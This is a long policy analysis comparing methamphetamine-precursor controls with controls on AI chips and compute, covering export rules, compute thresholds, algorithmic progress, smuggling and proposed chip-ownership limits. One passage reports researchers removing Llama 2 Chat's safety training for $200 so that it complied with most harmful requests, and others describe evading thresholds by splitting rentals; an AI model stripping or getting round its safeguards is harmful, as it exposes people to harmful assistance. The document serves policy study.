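The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of the advanced AI processors they export and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The purpose is to find legally exported chips that are later diverted to China.

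The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on each covered product that goes abroad. The mechanism could be software that checks the chip's location or periodic inspections at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, quotes the bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and objects that inspections announced in advance would give smugglers time to move chips, and that the bill's deadlines are too long.

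A location check built into a chip requires little effort even from small buyers, while an inspection would be a serious nuisance for a lab with four chips. The bill does not apply to chips sold and kept in the United States. But a manufacturer may find it cheaper to build one version for every market, and American buyers would then own chips that could report their location even though no law required it.

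The Senate included the Chip Security Act in its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). It also added two other measures, neither of which would apply to small buyers. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking machines.

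None of the three measures had become law by early December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's alleged links to a Chinese spy had improved their chances. It also reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group that wants such controls, put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65 percent. Congress passed the pharmacy logbook in much the same way, as part of a larger bill that members wanted for other reasons.

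### Laws on developers

Other laws use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers have to follow safety rules. These thresholds show how much compute legislators consider large, though the laws do not restrict who may buy or rent chips.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold as technology develops, without new legislation.

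The EU also has a threshold a hundred times lower. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Its developer has lighter duties than developers above the higher threshold, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. On the earlier estimate, a training run of this size costs about $500,000, which a small company could afford. Most people who adapt somebody else's model are exempt, because they count as its developer only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

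California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A start-up below that revenue threshold that trained such a model would still have to publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents.

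The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training their largest models. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained an agreement to replace this spending test with California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

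A revenue test spares small firms the strictest duties even if cheaper computing brings them over the compute threshold. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell can train a very capable model. California's law also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027, so legislators can expect regular advice on raising or lowering the thresholds.

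### Which way coverage moved

The controls moved in different directions depending on where the buyer was:

| Measure | Who must act | Quantity | What small buyers are spared | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export rule, October 2022 | Exporters | Any number of chips with TPP of 4,800 and fast connections | Everything, outside China | Starting point |
| Export rule, October 2023 | Exporters | Any number of chips with TPP of 4,800, or less if dense | Most gaming cards | Toward, abroad |
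| Executive order, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | Developers and cluster owners | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biology); 10^20 operations a second | Nearly everything | Neither |
| Cloud proposal, January 2024; not completed | Cloud providers | No minimum for identity checks | Reports on AI training | Toward, if adopted |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025; abandoned May 2025 | Exporters and foreign buyers | Any controlled chip | Licences up to about 1,700 H100s a year | Toward, then away |
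| China licensing, January 2026 | Exporters | Chips with TPP below 21,000 | Nothing new | Neither |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Exporters and data centers | About 750 H100s for listed customers; any number for five countries | Licences for small data centers, but not identity checks | Toward, abroad |
| Chip Security Act; pending | Chipmakers | Every covered chip exported | Chips that stay in the United States | Toward, if passed |
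| EU AI Act | Developers | 10^25 FLOP; lighter duties from 10^23 | Users and most people who adapt models | Toward smaller developers |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers | Compute and revenue tests; 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in the first two | The strictest duties, for firms with low revenue | Away from small firms |

US controls now apply to a foreign university that wants a few chips, and they may require proof of ownership from a foreign firm that rents them. None of these measures requires an American to show identification to buy or rent an AI chip at home. The only federal reporting requirement for domestic compute lasted 15 months.

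Part of the reason is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS impose a control first and invite comments afterwards, as it did in 2022, 2023 and 2026. BIS defended this in its 2023 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. DEA had to propose its cold-medicine rule, answer objections and wait, which gave Congress time to cancel it. A federal identity check on American buyers of compute would probably need either a slow procedure like DEA's or a new law, and it would affect people who can vote in American elections.

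## Pressure to bring smaller amounts of compute under control

At the end of 2026, no US rule requires Americans to show identification to buy or rent an AI chip. The lack of such a rule is easiest to defend while dangerous models need far more compute than ordinary people can get. Several developments could close that gap, and the most important is that reaching the same capability takes less compute every year.

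### Better algorithms and better data

Developers need less compute each year to train a model to a given level of performance, because their algorithms and data improve. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls differ a lot, partly because they measure different things.

The lower estimates of algorithmic progress cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better algorithms for language models were worth doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the standard estimate of about 3 times a year, which uses data from 2012 to 2023.

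*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so old and new models often have no test in common. The paper compares them by placing models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty. Its estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them, and six times a year is a reasonable middle figure.

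The post from MIRI argues for a much faster rate of 16 to 60 times a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stages that improve a model's skills and behavior. For each score on a general performance index, the author tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that amount fell. The median across scores is 16 times a year, and 60 is an average across scores with weights the author chose.

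This rate describes "catch-up" progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match a leader's past results falls. That is the right measure for a regulator worried about small buyers, but the estimate is probably too high. Developers may have trained newer models with these tests in mind. Many newer models also use more compute to answer questions, which a count of training compute leaves out. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

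The research group Epoch AI finds in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

### From 8,000 chips to 100

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second at full speed. At 40 percent use, it completes about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, therefore takes about 8,000 chip-years, or 8,000 chips for a year or 32,000 for three months.

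If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches a smaller amount is:

Years = ln(8,000 ÷ smaller amount in chip-years) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

| Yearly factor | Years until 100 chip-years | Years until 16 chip-years | Years until 1 chip-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

Sastry and colleagues assumed a rental price of $5.60 an hour. At that price, 8,000 chip-years cost about $390 million, 100 cost about $5 million, and one costs about $49,000. A small company could afford 100 chip-years, and some individuals could afford one. Compute rules therefore have several years on the slower estimates, and about one year on the fastest, before a small firm can afford a capability that now needs a giant cluster.

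The right-hand columns are much less certain than the left-hand ones. They assume that the past trend continues until the compute requirement has fallen 8,000-fold, and nobody has seen the requirement for a single capability fall that far at a steady rate. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which at large scale was equivalent to having 10 to 50 times more compute. Somebody with a few chips may therefore gain less than the average from algorithmic progress.

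The calculation also does not measure danger. Once a capability requires just 100 chips, a government would have a reason to control that amount only if the capability could do serious harm and defenses against it had not improved in the meantime.

### Models that never needed much compute

Some risks already fall outside any rule about large training runs. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins better than any person could and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. They also describe how researchers used $200 and one chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model anyone could download. The model then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

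To prevent that experiment through compute controls, a government would have to monitor people who use a single chip for a few hours. Sastry and colleagues conclude that such cases need other kinds of policy. Their argument is persuasive because a rule strict enough to stop a $200 job would apply to almost every machine learning student.

### Gaming cards

Restrictions on data-center chips also give buyers a reason to use consumer hardware. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines whether China could build large AI systems from gaming cards, which use graphics processing units (GPUs), as most AI data centers do. The report cites news reports that Chinese workshops were already adding memory to gaming cards or reshaping them for data centers.

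A high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center chip. IAPS estimated that the data-center chip would train a large model about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast by 2035. On the 2025 figures, gaming cards provide the same training speed for less than a third of the price, before the extra spending on electricity, networking and engineering. Gaming cards also have less memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, while the H100, a data-center chip, has 80.

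IAPS simulated three cases up to 2035. In one, Chinese buyers import cards legally but slowly enough not to provoke new controls. In another, they spend heavily and keep full access to the market, which IAPS considers implausible. In the third, they face stricter enforcement and have to buy some cards from smugglers. A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, and better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third.

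Such a stockpile of gaming cards would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, but would probably provide no more than a fifth as much compute as China's own AI chips. Gaming cards are therefore a supplement for a country that can make its own chips, and would matter more to a group that can't.

IAPS's recommendations would mostly affect exporters. BIS would monitor shipments, refuse licence exemptions to companies on US blacklists and make manufacturers investigate suspicious customers. IAPS wants to keep the exemption for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, at least for now, because nobody has found a technical definition that chip designers could not get around. None of these measures would require gamers to register their cards. But buyers would make the same substitution under a domestic limit on AI chips, and to stop them a regulator would have to cover gaming cards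 too.

### Dividing the work

A developer can also stay below a threshold by splitting a job among several sites. This is difficult for large training runs, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and slow connections leave them waiting. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues thought it technically infeasible to train a model on a very large number of scattered gaming cards. They expected that better methods might let developers divide a run among several data centers, making each site smaller and harder to identify.

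Decentralized training has progressed since then, but by July 2026 the largest successful run had reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Scott Alexander's essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. That run used proper AI chips in different locations, so it does not show that home computers could do the same.

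As training becomes more efficient, decentralized runs will need less than a 1,000-fold increase in compute to match today's frontier. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold each year, a decentralized run of the present size could match it in just under four years. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, that would take a little over six years. Growth in the size of decentralized runs would shorten both periods.

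Splitting a job among customer accounts is easier than splitting it among distant chips, since the accounts may rent machines in the same building. A provider can add up the compute rented by related accounts, but it cannot see what a customer rents elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The software is less accurate when a job is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

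Compute providers could share records, as pharmacies did, but if the reporting threshold were high, customers could still avoid detection by splitting their rentals among providers. If each provider reported only customers who rented 1,000 or more chips, someone could rent 900 from each of ten providers without appearing in the records.

### Smuggling and intermediaries

Export controls already apply to single chips going to China, so a smuggler can't avoid them by keeping a shipment small. Their weakness is that a seller usually knows only the first buyer. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that people were trying to get around the controls by smuggling chips, buying uncontrolled ones and renting compute through the cloud.

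Exemptions for small orders in other countries can help intermediaries smuggle chips. Under the abandoned Diffusion rule's low-volume exemption, 60 front companies could each have bought about 1,700 H100s a year, or more than 100,000 in total. Each would have had to sign a certification, but a company set up for smuggling would presumably have signed it.

The rule's national limits were meant to leave fewer surplus chips in third countries, so that fewer could eventually reach China. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, interprets the limits as an admission that officials could not police every site.

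Licence conditions do not solve the problem either. Since January 2026, Chinese companies that want Nvidia's H200 have had to supply a security plan, but IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* argues that BIS has almost no power to enforce the plan after the chips leave the United States.

These difficulties strengthen the case for tracking each chip after its sale, as the Chip Security Act would. Regulators cannot know in advance which chips buyers will divert, so tracking has to cover honest small buyers too. Smuggling can therefore bring small owners under control even if every smuggler works for a large company or a foreign government.

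The same pressure could lead to controls on sales within the United States. A domestic buyer can resell chips to an exporter without the original seller finding out. If much of the smuggled supply came from domestic purchases, the government would have a good reason to ask American buyers for identification. If it checked only large orders, smugglers would have a reason to place smaller ones.

### Proposals for limits of eight or 16 chips

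A few researchers think the danger justifies limits at this scale now. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, an AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current methods.

In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight H100s, the number in one standard server, unless the chips are monitored. They regret the restriction but consider the loss small, since nine of these chips cost at least $270,000. In their view, a limit that is too low holds back a few interesting projects, while one that is too high "means everyone dies".

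Yudkowsky went further in an earlier article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He called for a ceiling on training compute that governments would keep lowering as algorithms improved, and for tracking all GPUs sold. Taken literally, the tracking would cover every gaming card.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned similar ideas into a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which has these limits:

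| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it |
| Training | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a monitored facility |

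The limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI more capable, because better algorithms would otherwise make any fixed limit too high.

The 16-chip limit helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored set of that size could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but reaching the banned range would be impractical.

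Scher and colleagues say that the limit would have little effect on hobbyists and consumers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and someone with a few old games consoles would not accidentally exceed the limit. They also considered registering every sale of a chip as powerful as an H100, but settled for "reasonable efforts" to monitor such sales because they expected few powerful chips to be unaccounted for once governments had found all the larger clusters.

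This is true of most households but less so of small businesses. The draft counts total computing capacity and includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Sixteen H100s equal about 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards by the measure of processing power in US export rules. Those 48 cards cost roughly $77,000 at their original price. An internet café with 50 high-end gaming computers could exceed the limit without training a model. If the limit fell to eight H100s, which the draft mentions as a possibility, 24 cards would be enough. The treaty's technical staff could exempt such businesses, but the draft does not.

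The case for these limits depends heavily on how likely extinction is. If a mistake would kill everyone, it makes sense to accept large burdens to prevent it. But the same reasoning would support a limit of four chips, or one. Scher and colleagues don't go lower mainly for practical reasons, and by their own account even a limit of 16 is hard to enforce. They think governments can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but that the search may become quite difficult below 100.

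The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last longer only if the United States and China agreed to keep it. This would let officials respond to a sudden breakthrough, but owners of small clusters would have little time to object.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that compute limits can work forever, because people could study existing models to invent more efficient algorithms.

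### A strict plan that leaves consumers alone

A proposal can be strict about large data centers without applying to individuals. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centers to register and accept inspections, and owners to get permission before reselling chips.

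According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were at sites its auditors could check. The plan can work with a few chips missing, so the countries would not need to find every small owner.

Phones and laptops would be exempt because they are so poorly suited to training frontier models. The plan estimates that training one such model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might cap the total and let manufacturers trade permits, or require a redesign that prevented consumer chips from training AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Buyers might pay more, but they would not need a licence.

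A redesign would restrict what people could do with their own computers, but it would not require anyone to record their names or carry out millions of inspections. A government that feared consumer hardware would probably prefer this to a pharmacy-style log.

Alexander compares the plan with the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. He says those rules add little to the price but are extremely burdensome for doctors and patients, who deal with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. He argues that they have not created a surveillance state. But the example also shows that such rules can extend to each patient's purchases, which pharmacies enter in a database that doctors across the state can search.

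### Reasons to raise the thresholds

Large training runs are growing, and small ones are becoming more capable. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a developer whose largest run uses a tenth of the threshold amount will cross the threshold in about a year and a half. A fixed threshold therefore covers more companies each year, even if the law does not change.

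This is one reason to raise thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The AI Act has no formula for changing the threshold automatically.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger it addresses. If the main concern is new and poorly understood capabilities, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, because those capabilities usually appear there first. If the concern is one particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve. Sastry and colleagues expect the most capable models to remain with a few developers as long as larger runs keep producing better results.

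The leaders' head start could also make the second concern less urgent, because developers and governments can study a dangerous capability and prepare defenses while only a few companies have it. On the earlier calculation, they would have about two and a half years before the compute requirement, falling sixfold each year, dropped from 8,000 chip-years to 100. That may be enough time to fix weaknesses in software, but it is much less clear that it would be enough to protect people from a new disease.

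Frontier training runs may not keep growing. Chips and electricity are limited, and researchers expect developers to exhaust the supply of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. If frontier runs stopped growing while efficiency kept improving, smaller developers would catch up, and the case for watching only the largest runs would weaken.

Critics also doubt that training compute is a good measure of risk at any level. It does not capture later improvements to a model or what people use the model for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only to identify models for closer examination. Under this approach, a regulator could respond to a dangerous small model by testing that model, without lowering the threshold for everyone.

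Verification is another obstacle to low thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU and the United States had relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent way to check the figures. Low thresholds would make checking even harder, because regulators would receive reports from thousands of small companies rather than a few large ones.

### Safeguards for small users

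Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute policy. The first excludes small-scale and consumer computing, which would directly prevent an extension of controls to retail sales. The third limits advance controls to harms too large for anyone to compensate, which would make such an extension harder to justify.

The second guardrail is to protect privacy. Identity checks would apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute, and providers could rely on information they already have, such as the number of chip-hours. Future hardware might confirm whether a job complied with the rules by sending only a yes or no, without revealing anything else about the job.

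The fourth is to review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. A review could loosen rules that are too strict or tighten ones that are too weak. The fifth is to set legal limits on what regulators can demand and from whom, consult the public on new rules, and have an official inside the agency represent consumers.

The first and fourth guardrails could conflict. Suppose an annual review found that a dangerous model now needed only 20 gaming cards. Keeping the exclusion would leave the danger uncontrolled, while lowering the threshold would bring consumers under the rules. Sastry and colleagues say governments may then need to rely more on tools other than compute controls. Officials might disagree, especially if they already had a working system for monitoring chips and no good alternative. The exclusion would be safer in a statute, where Sastry and colleagues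 recommend putting their safeguards when possible, because an agency would need the legislature's approval to remove it.

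## Where the comparison between pseudoephedrine and compute holds and fails

The 1988 precursor law did not cover small buyers, and Sastry and colleagues want compute controls to exclude them too. Whether that exclusion would last longer for compute than it did for cold medicine depends on how similar the two cases are.

### The argument step by step

The history of pseudoephedrine suggests this argument for expecting controls on individuals:

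1. A government controls an input in bulk and exempts small amounts or ordinary products.
2. People who want the input for a harmful purpose switch to the exempt source.
3. Officials gather evidence of the switch and close the exemption.
4. The same thing happens to the next exemption, until the only purchases left to control are those of individuals.

Methamphetamine precursor controls took 17 years, from August 1989 to September 2006, to move from bulk sales to pharmacy logs. For compute, some of this process has already happened abroad. US export rules at first exempted chips with slow connections, and they still exempt most gaming cards. Inside the United States, there are hardly any bulk controls to avoid. State laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but nobody needs a licence to buy 100,000 chips.

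People have little reason to look for an exempt source unless the rule blocks them or is expensive to follow. A methamphetamine producer could hardly show identification and order ephedrine in bulk. A company that trains a model above California's threshold can publish its plan and continue, which is almost certainly cheaper than disguising the training run. Chinese companies faced refusals as well as paperwork, and they behaved more like the drug producers. They bought chips with slower connections, rented computing time in Southeast Asia and used smugglers.

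US officials closed gaps in the chip controls faster than they had in the medicine controls. Ephedrine tablets stayed exempt for nearly five years, and cold medicine in blister packs for about ten. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the exemption for chips with slow connections to other chips after about a year and restricted chip rentals after four.

The final step is the weakest, because closing exemptions does not have to end with individuals. A rule only has to cover the smallest amount that is enough for the harmful purpose. A small methamphetamine lab's batch weighed no more than about six people's monthly allowance of pseudoephedrine, so a government could not restrict small labs' supply without restricting shoppers. If a dangerous model needs 1,000 chips, regulators can close every exemption down to 1,000 chips and then stop. Better algorithms would give them a reason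 to go further by reducing the number of chips needed, so the forecast depends heavily on the estimates of algorithmic progress.

### Six features of the two inputs

| Feature | Pseudoephedrine | Compute | Effect on the chance of retail controls on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases needed for one harmful use | About six monthly allowances, by weight | About 70 million hours on one H100 to train a model at 10^26 FLOP; very few to alter an existing model | Lower for now |
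| Lawful small buyers | About 133 million purchases a year | Few for AI chips, many for gaming cards and cloud accounts | Higher for AI chips, lower for gaming cards |
| Producers upstream | Nine factories made most of the supply | One company makes most advanced AI chips | Lower |
| Durability | The user consumes the tablet | A chip lasts and its owner can resell it | Favors a registry over a purchase log |
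| Visible local harm | Fires, toxic waste, injured children | Little that anyone could trace to a purchase of chips | Lower |
| Foreign replacement | Methamphetamine from Mexico | Chinese chips and downloadable models | Unclear |

The first row shows how differently purchase limits would work. An organizer pooling purchases to get 70 million chip-hours would need 70,000 people to each rent an H100 for 1,000 hours, and would then have to make the chips work together. Preventing that doesn't require a limit on individuals. At the other extreme, no practical limit could stop someone from repeating the $200 job that removed Llama 2 Chat's safety training. A purchase limit is most useful between these extremes, when a harmful use takes more than an ordinary customer buys but less than a large company buys. Pseudoephedrine was in that range until producers learned to make smaller batches. As algorithms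 improve, the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall into that range, and could later fall below it.

The number of lawful buyers affects the politics of a control as well as its cost. Precursor law tightened first on products with few buyers. Ephedrine-only tablets, which had few customers, lost their threshold 12 years before shops had to log sales of cold medicine, which had millions. An H100 costs about $30,000, so few individuals own one, and legislators could easily regulate them. Gamers are a much larger group, and a rule requiring them to register their graphics cards would probably meet the kind of resistance that protected blister packs of cold medicine.

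Compute is more concentrated upstream than pseudoephedrine was. Sastry and colleagues report that TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics processors. Dobkin and Nicosia argue that a concentrated market made the success of 1995 possible, but concentration did not make that success last. Chipmakers can also build a location check or a networking limit into their product, which drug makers could not do with a tablet. Such controls might make a pharmacy-style log unnecessary, but they would put the restriction inside every chip, including those that small buyers own.

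A chip's long life makes the pharmacy log a poor model for chip sales. The limit of 9 grams in 30 days is based on the assumption that a patient finishes one box before buying the next. Under a limit of one H100 a month, someone who bought one every month would have 60 after five years, and could add more from the second-hand market. To prevent this, the government would have to record what people own and every later transfer, as the 16-chip limit proposed by Scher and colleagues would require in practice. That would intrude on owners more than a log does, because it would continue for as long as they kept the chip. But inspectors would also have a chip to look for, whereas a diverted tablet is soon made into methamphetamine.

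Rented compute is more like a pseudoephedrine tablet than a purchased chip is. Nobody can save an hour of computing for next month or sell it after using it, so a log with a monthly limit would make sense. The provider also keeps the chip and can stop a job while it is running, which gives it much more control than a pharmacist has after a sale. A government could therefore use a log for cloud customers and a registry for chip owners, or only one of the two.

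Local harm did a lot to bring about the pharmacy rules, because states and counties paid to clean up the labs. Small-scale computing also causes some noticeable harm, such as fake images of real people. But as Sastry and colleagues observe, a phone can already run an image generator, so a control on AI chips would not prevent this harm. A legislature is more likely to ban the images. The harms that would justify a limit on chips, such as help with a biological weapon, might happen once and far from the computer's owner, so county officials would have no rising cleanup bills to show their legislators.

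Methamphetamine made in Mexico undermined the drug controls by replacing the domestic product. The closest equivalent for compute is a foreign model that anyone can download. Chatham House argues that US chip controls limited Chinese companies' computing resources but did not stop the Chinese developer DeepSeek from releasing a competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. An American who downloaded such a model would not have to pass an identity check for training compute. This makes a domestic retail control less useful, but it may not make lawmakers much less likely to adopt one. Congress passed the 2005 Act even though Mexican organizations already supplied most of the methamphetamine in the United States.

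### How the two industries behaved

The medicine makers first lobbied for exemptions, in 1987 and again in 1996, and later paid for NPLEx to avoid prescription laws. By April 2010 they wanted the federal government to go further. CHPA's *OTC Industry Calls on Congress to Toughen Combat Meth Act* (2010) asks for a single national tracking system, which ten states had by then required by law. Congress has still left tracking to the states.

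Chip companies have so far behaved more like the medicine makers of the 1980s and 1990s. Industry protests helped end the Diffusion rule. Nvidia also redesigned its products to stay outside export controls, as medicine makers did when they sold new versions of their brands with phenylephrine instead of pseudoephedrine. But phenylephrine was useless to methamphetamine producers, while Nvidia's redesigned chips, the A800 and H800, were still good for training AI.

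Nvidia has reportedly refused to supply companies that rent more than half their chips to Chinese customers, a voluntary restraint similar to the sales limits that pharmacy chains adopted before federal law required them. However, cloud companies do not seem to have created anything like NPLEx, and they have had little reason to, since the government never finalized its 2024 proposal for identity checks.

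If Congress seriously considered requiring licences for small customers, a shared log would be an obvious alternative for cloud companies to offer. It would cost them little, since they already record who rents what for billing. Large providers might welcome the rule if smaller competitors found it harder to comply. Sastry and colleagues warn more generally that powerful companies may try to use compute regulation for their own ends. Small customers could therefore end up in a log before any legislature had decided they were dangerous.

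### Comparisons with cold tablets and uranium

People have already compared compute to pseudoephedrine in online debate about AI risk. In one exchange, a participant argued that compute would be harder to control than pseudoephedrine, but not fundamentally different, and that similar strategies would work. Someone replied that pseudoephedrine controls are only mostly effective. If AI could help someone make a biological weapon, missing a single chip might be like missing a single dose of pseudoephedrine that could kill most of humanity.

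The first position assumed that building a superintelligence would take a huge project, and that many years would pass before a few consumer chips were enough. The other participant answered that a malicious person would not need a superintelligence, because models that anyone could download already contained a great deal of information about genetic engineering. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because a model can contain that information and still be far from able to guide someone through making a pathogen. The answer also concerns running an existing model, which a limit on training would not affect.

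The objection about leaks is much stronger. The 36 percent fall in discovered labs was worthwhile because each lab was a separate fire risk, but a similar reduction would be far too small if a single failure could kill millions. Stakes that high might justify very strict retail controls, or they might mean that governments need vaccines and other defenses because no control on purchases will be good enough.

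Sastry and colleagues develop their comparison between compute and uranium in an appendix. Companies mine uranium ore, process it into a powder called yellowcake and enrich it into fuel or weapons material. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and regulators can measure the output of each. Governments record who made nuclear material, where it went and how people used it, and they check the records with inspections and remote monitoring. Sastry and colleagues partly credit this system for the absence of nuclear terrorism in almost 80 years.

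Chips should be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer. The equipment and materials covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries restrict nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison between chips and uranium. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than like the uranium. It also emits no radiation, so customs officers and inspectors would lose one of their best ways of finding it. They also point out that people who have learned how to design a nuclear weapon still lack the material to build one. But someone with moderate skills who obtains a copy of a trained model can skip the training, which takes most of the compute.

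A more important difference for small buyers is that physics sets a minimum amount of enriched uranium for a bomb, so controls built around that amount can keep working for decades. Compute has no known minimum of this kind, and the amount needed for a given capability falls every year. Uranium controls are therefore good evidence that governments can track a dangerous input for a long time, but poor evidence that they can keep ignoring small amounts of compute.

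### Controls that did not spread

Pseudoephedrine is an obvious precedent because its controls spread to individuals, but a case chosen for that reason cannot show how often controls spread. The other chemicals regulated under the same law provide a rough check. DEA's *List I and List II Chemicals* lists 41 controlled chemicals, and the agency's manual lists 47. According to the Congressional Research Service, the purchase limits, logbook and counter rules cover only three of them (ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and phenylpropanolamine), and only in nonprescription medicines.

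The share is low partly because shoppers have no use for many of the other chemicals. But acetone, a List II solvent, is sold as nail-polish remover, and federal law does not require its buyers to sign a log. Such chemicals have so many everyday uses that a log would record a huge number of innocent purchases. Producers can also probably switch solvents more easily than they can replace the precursor.

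Congress also protected the bulk thresholds without lowering them. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is a crime to distribute a reportable amount of a listed chemical in small units to evade the record-keeping or reporting rules. A compute law could similarly punish customers who split a large job among several accounts to avoid a report. Somebody would have to notice the pattern, and prosecutors would then have to prove intent, but honest small users would have no new duties.

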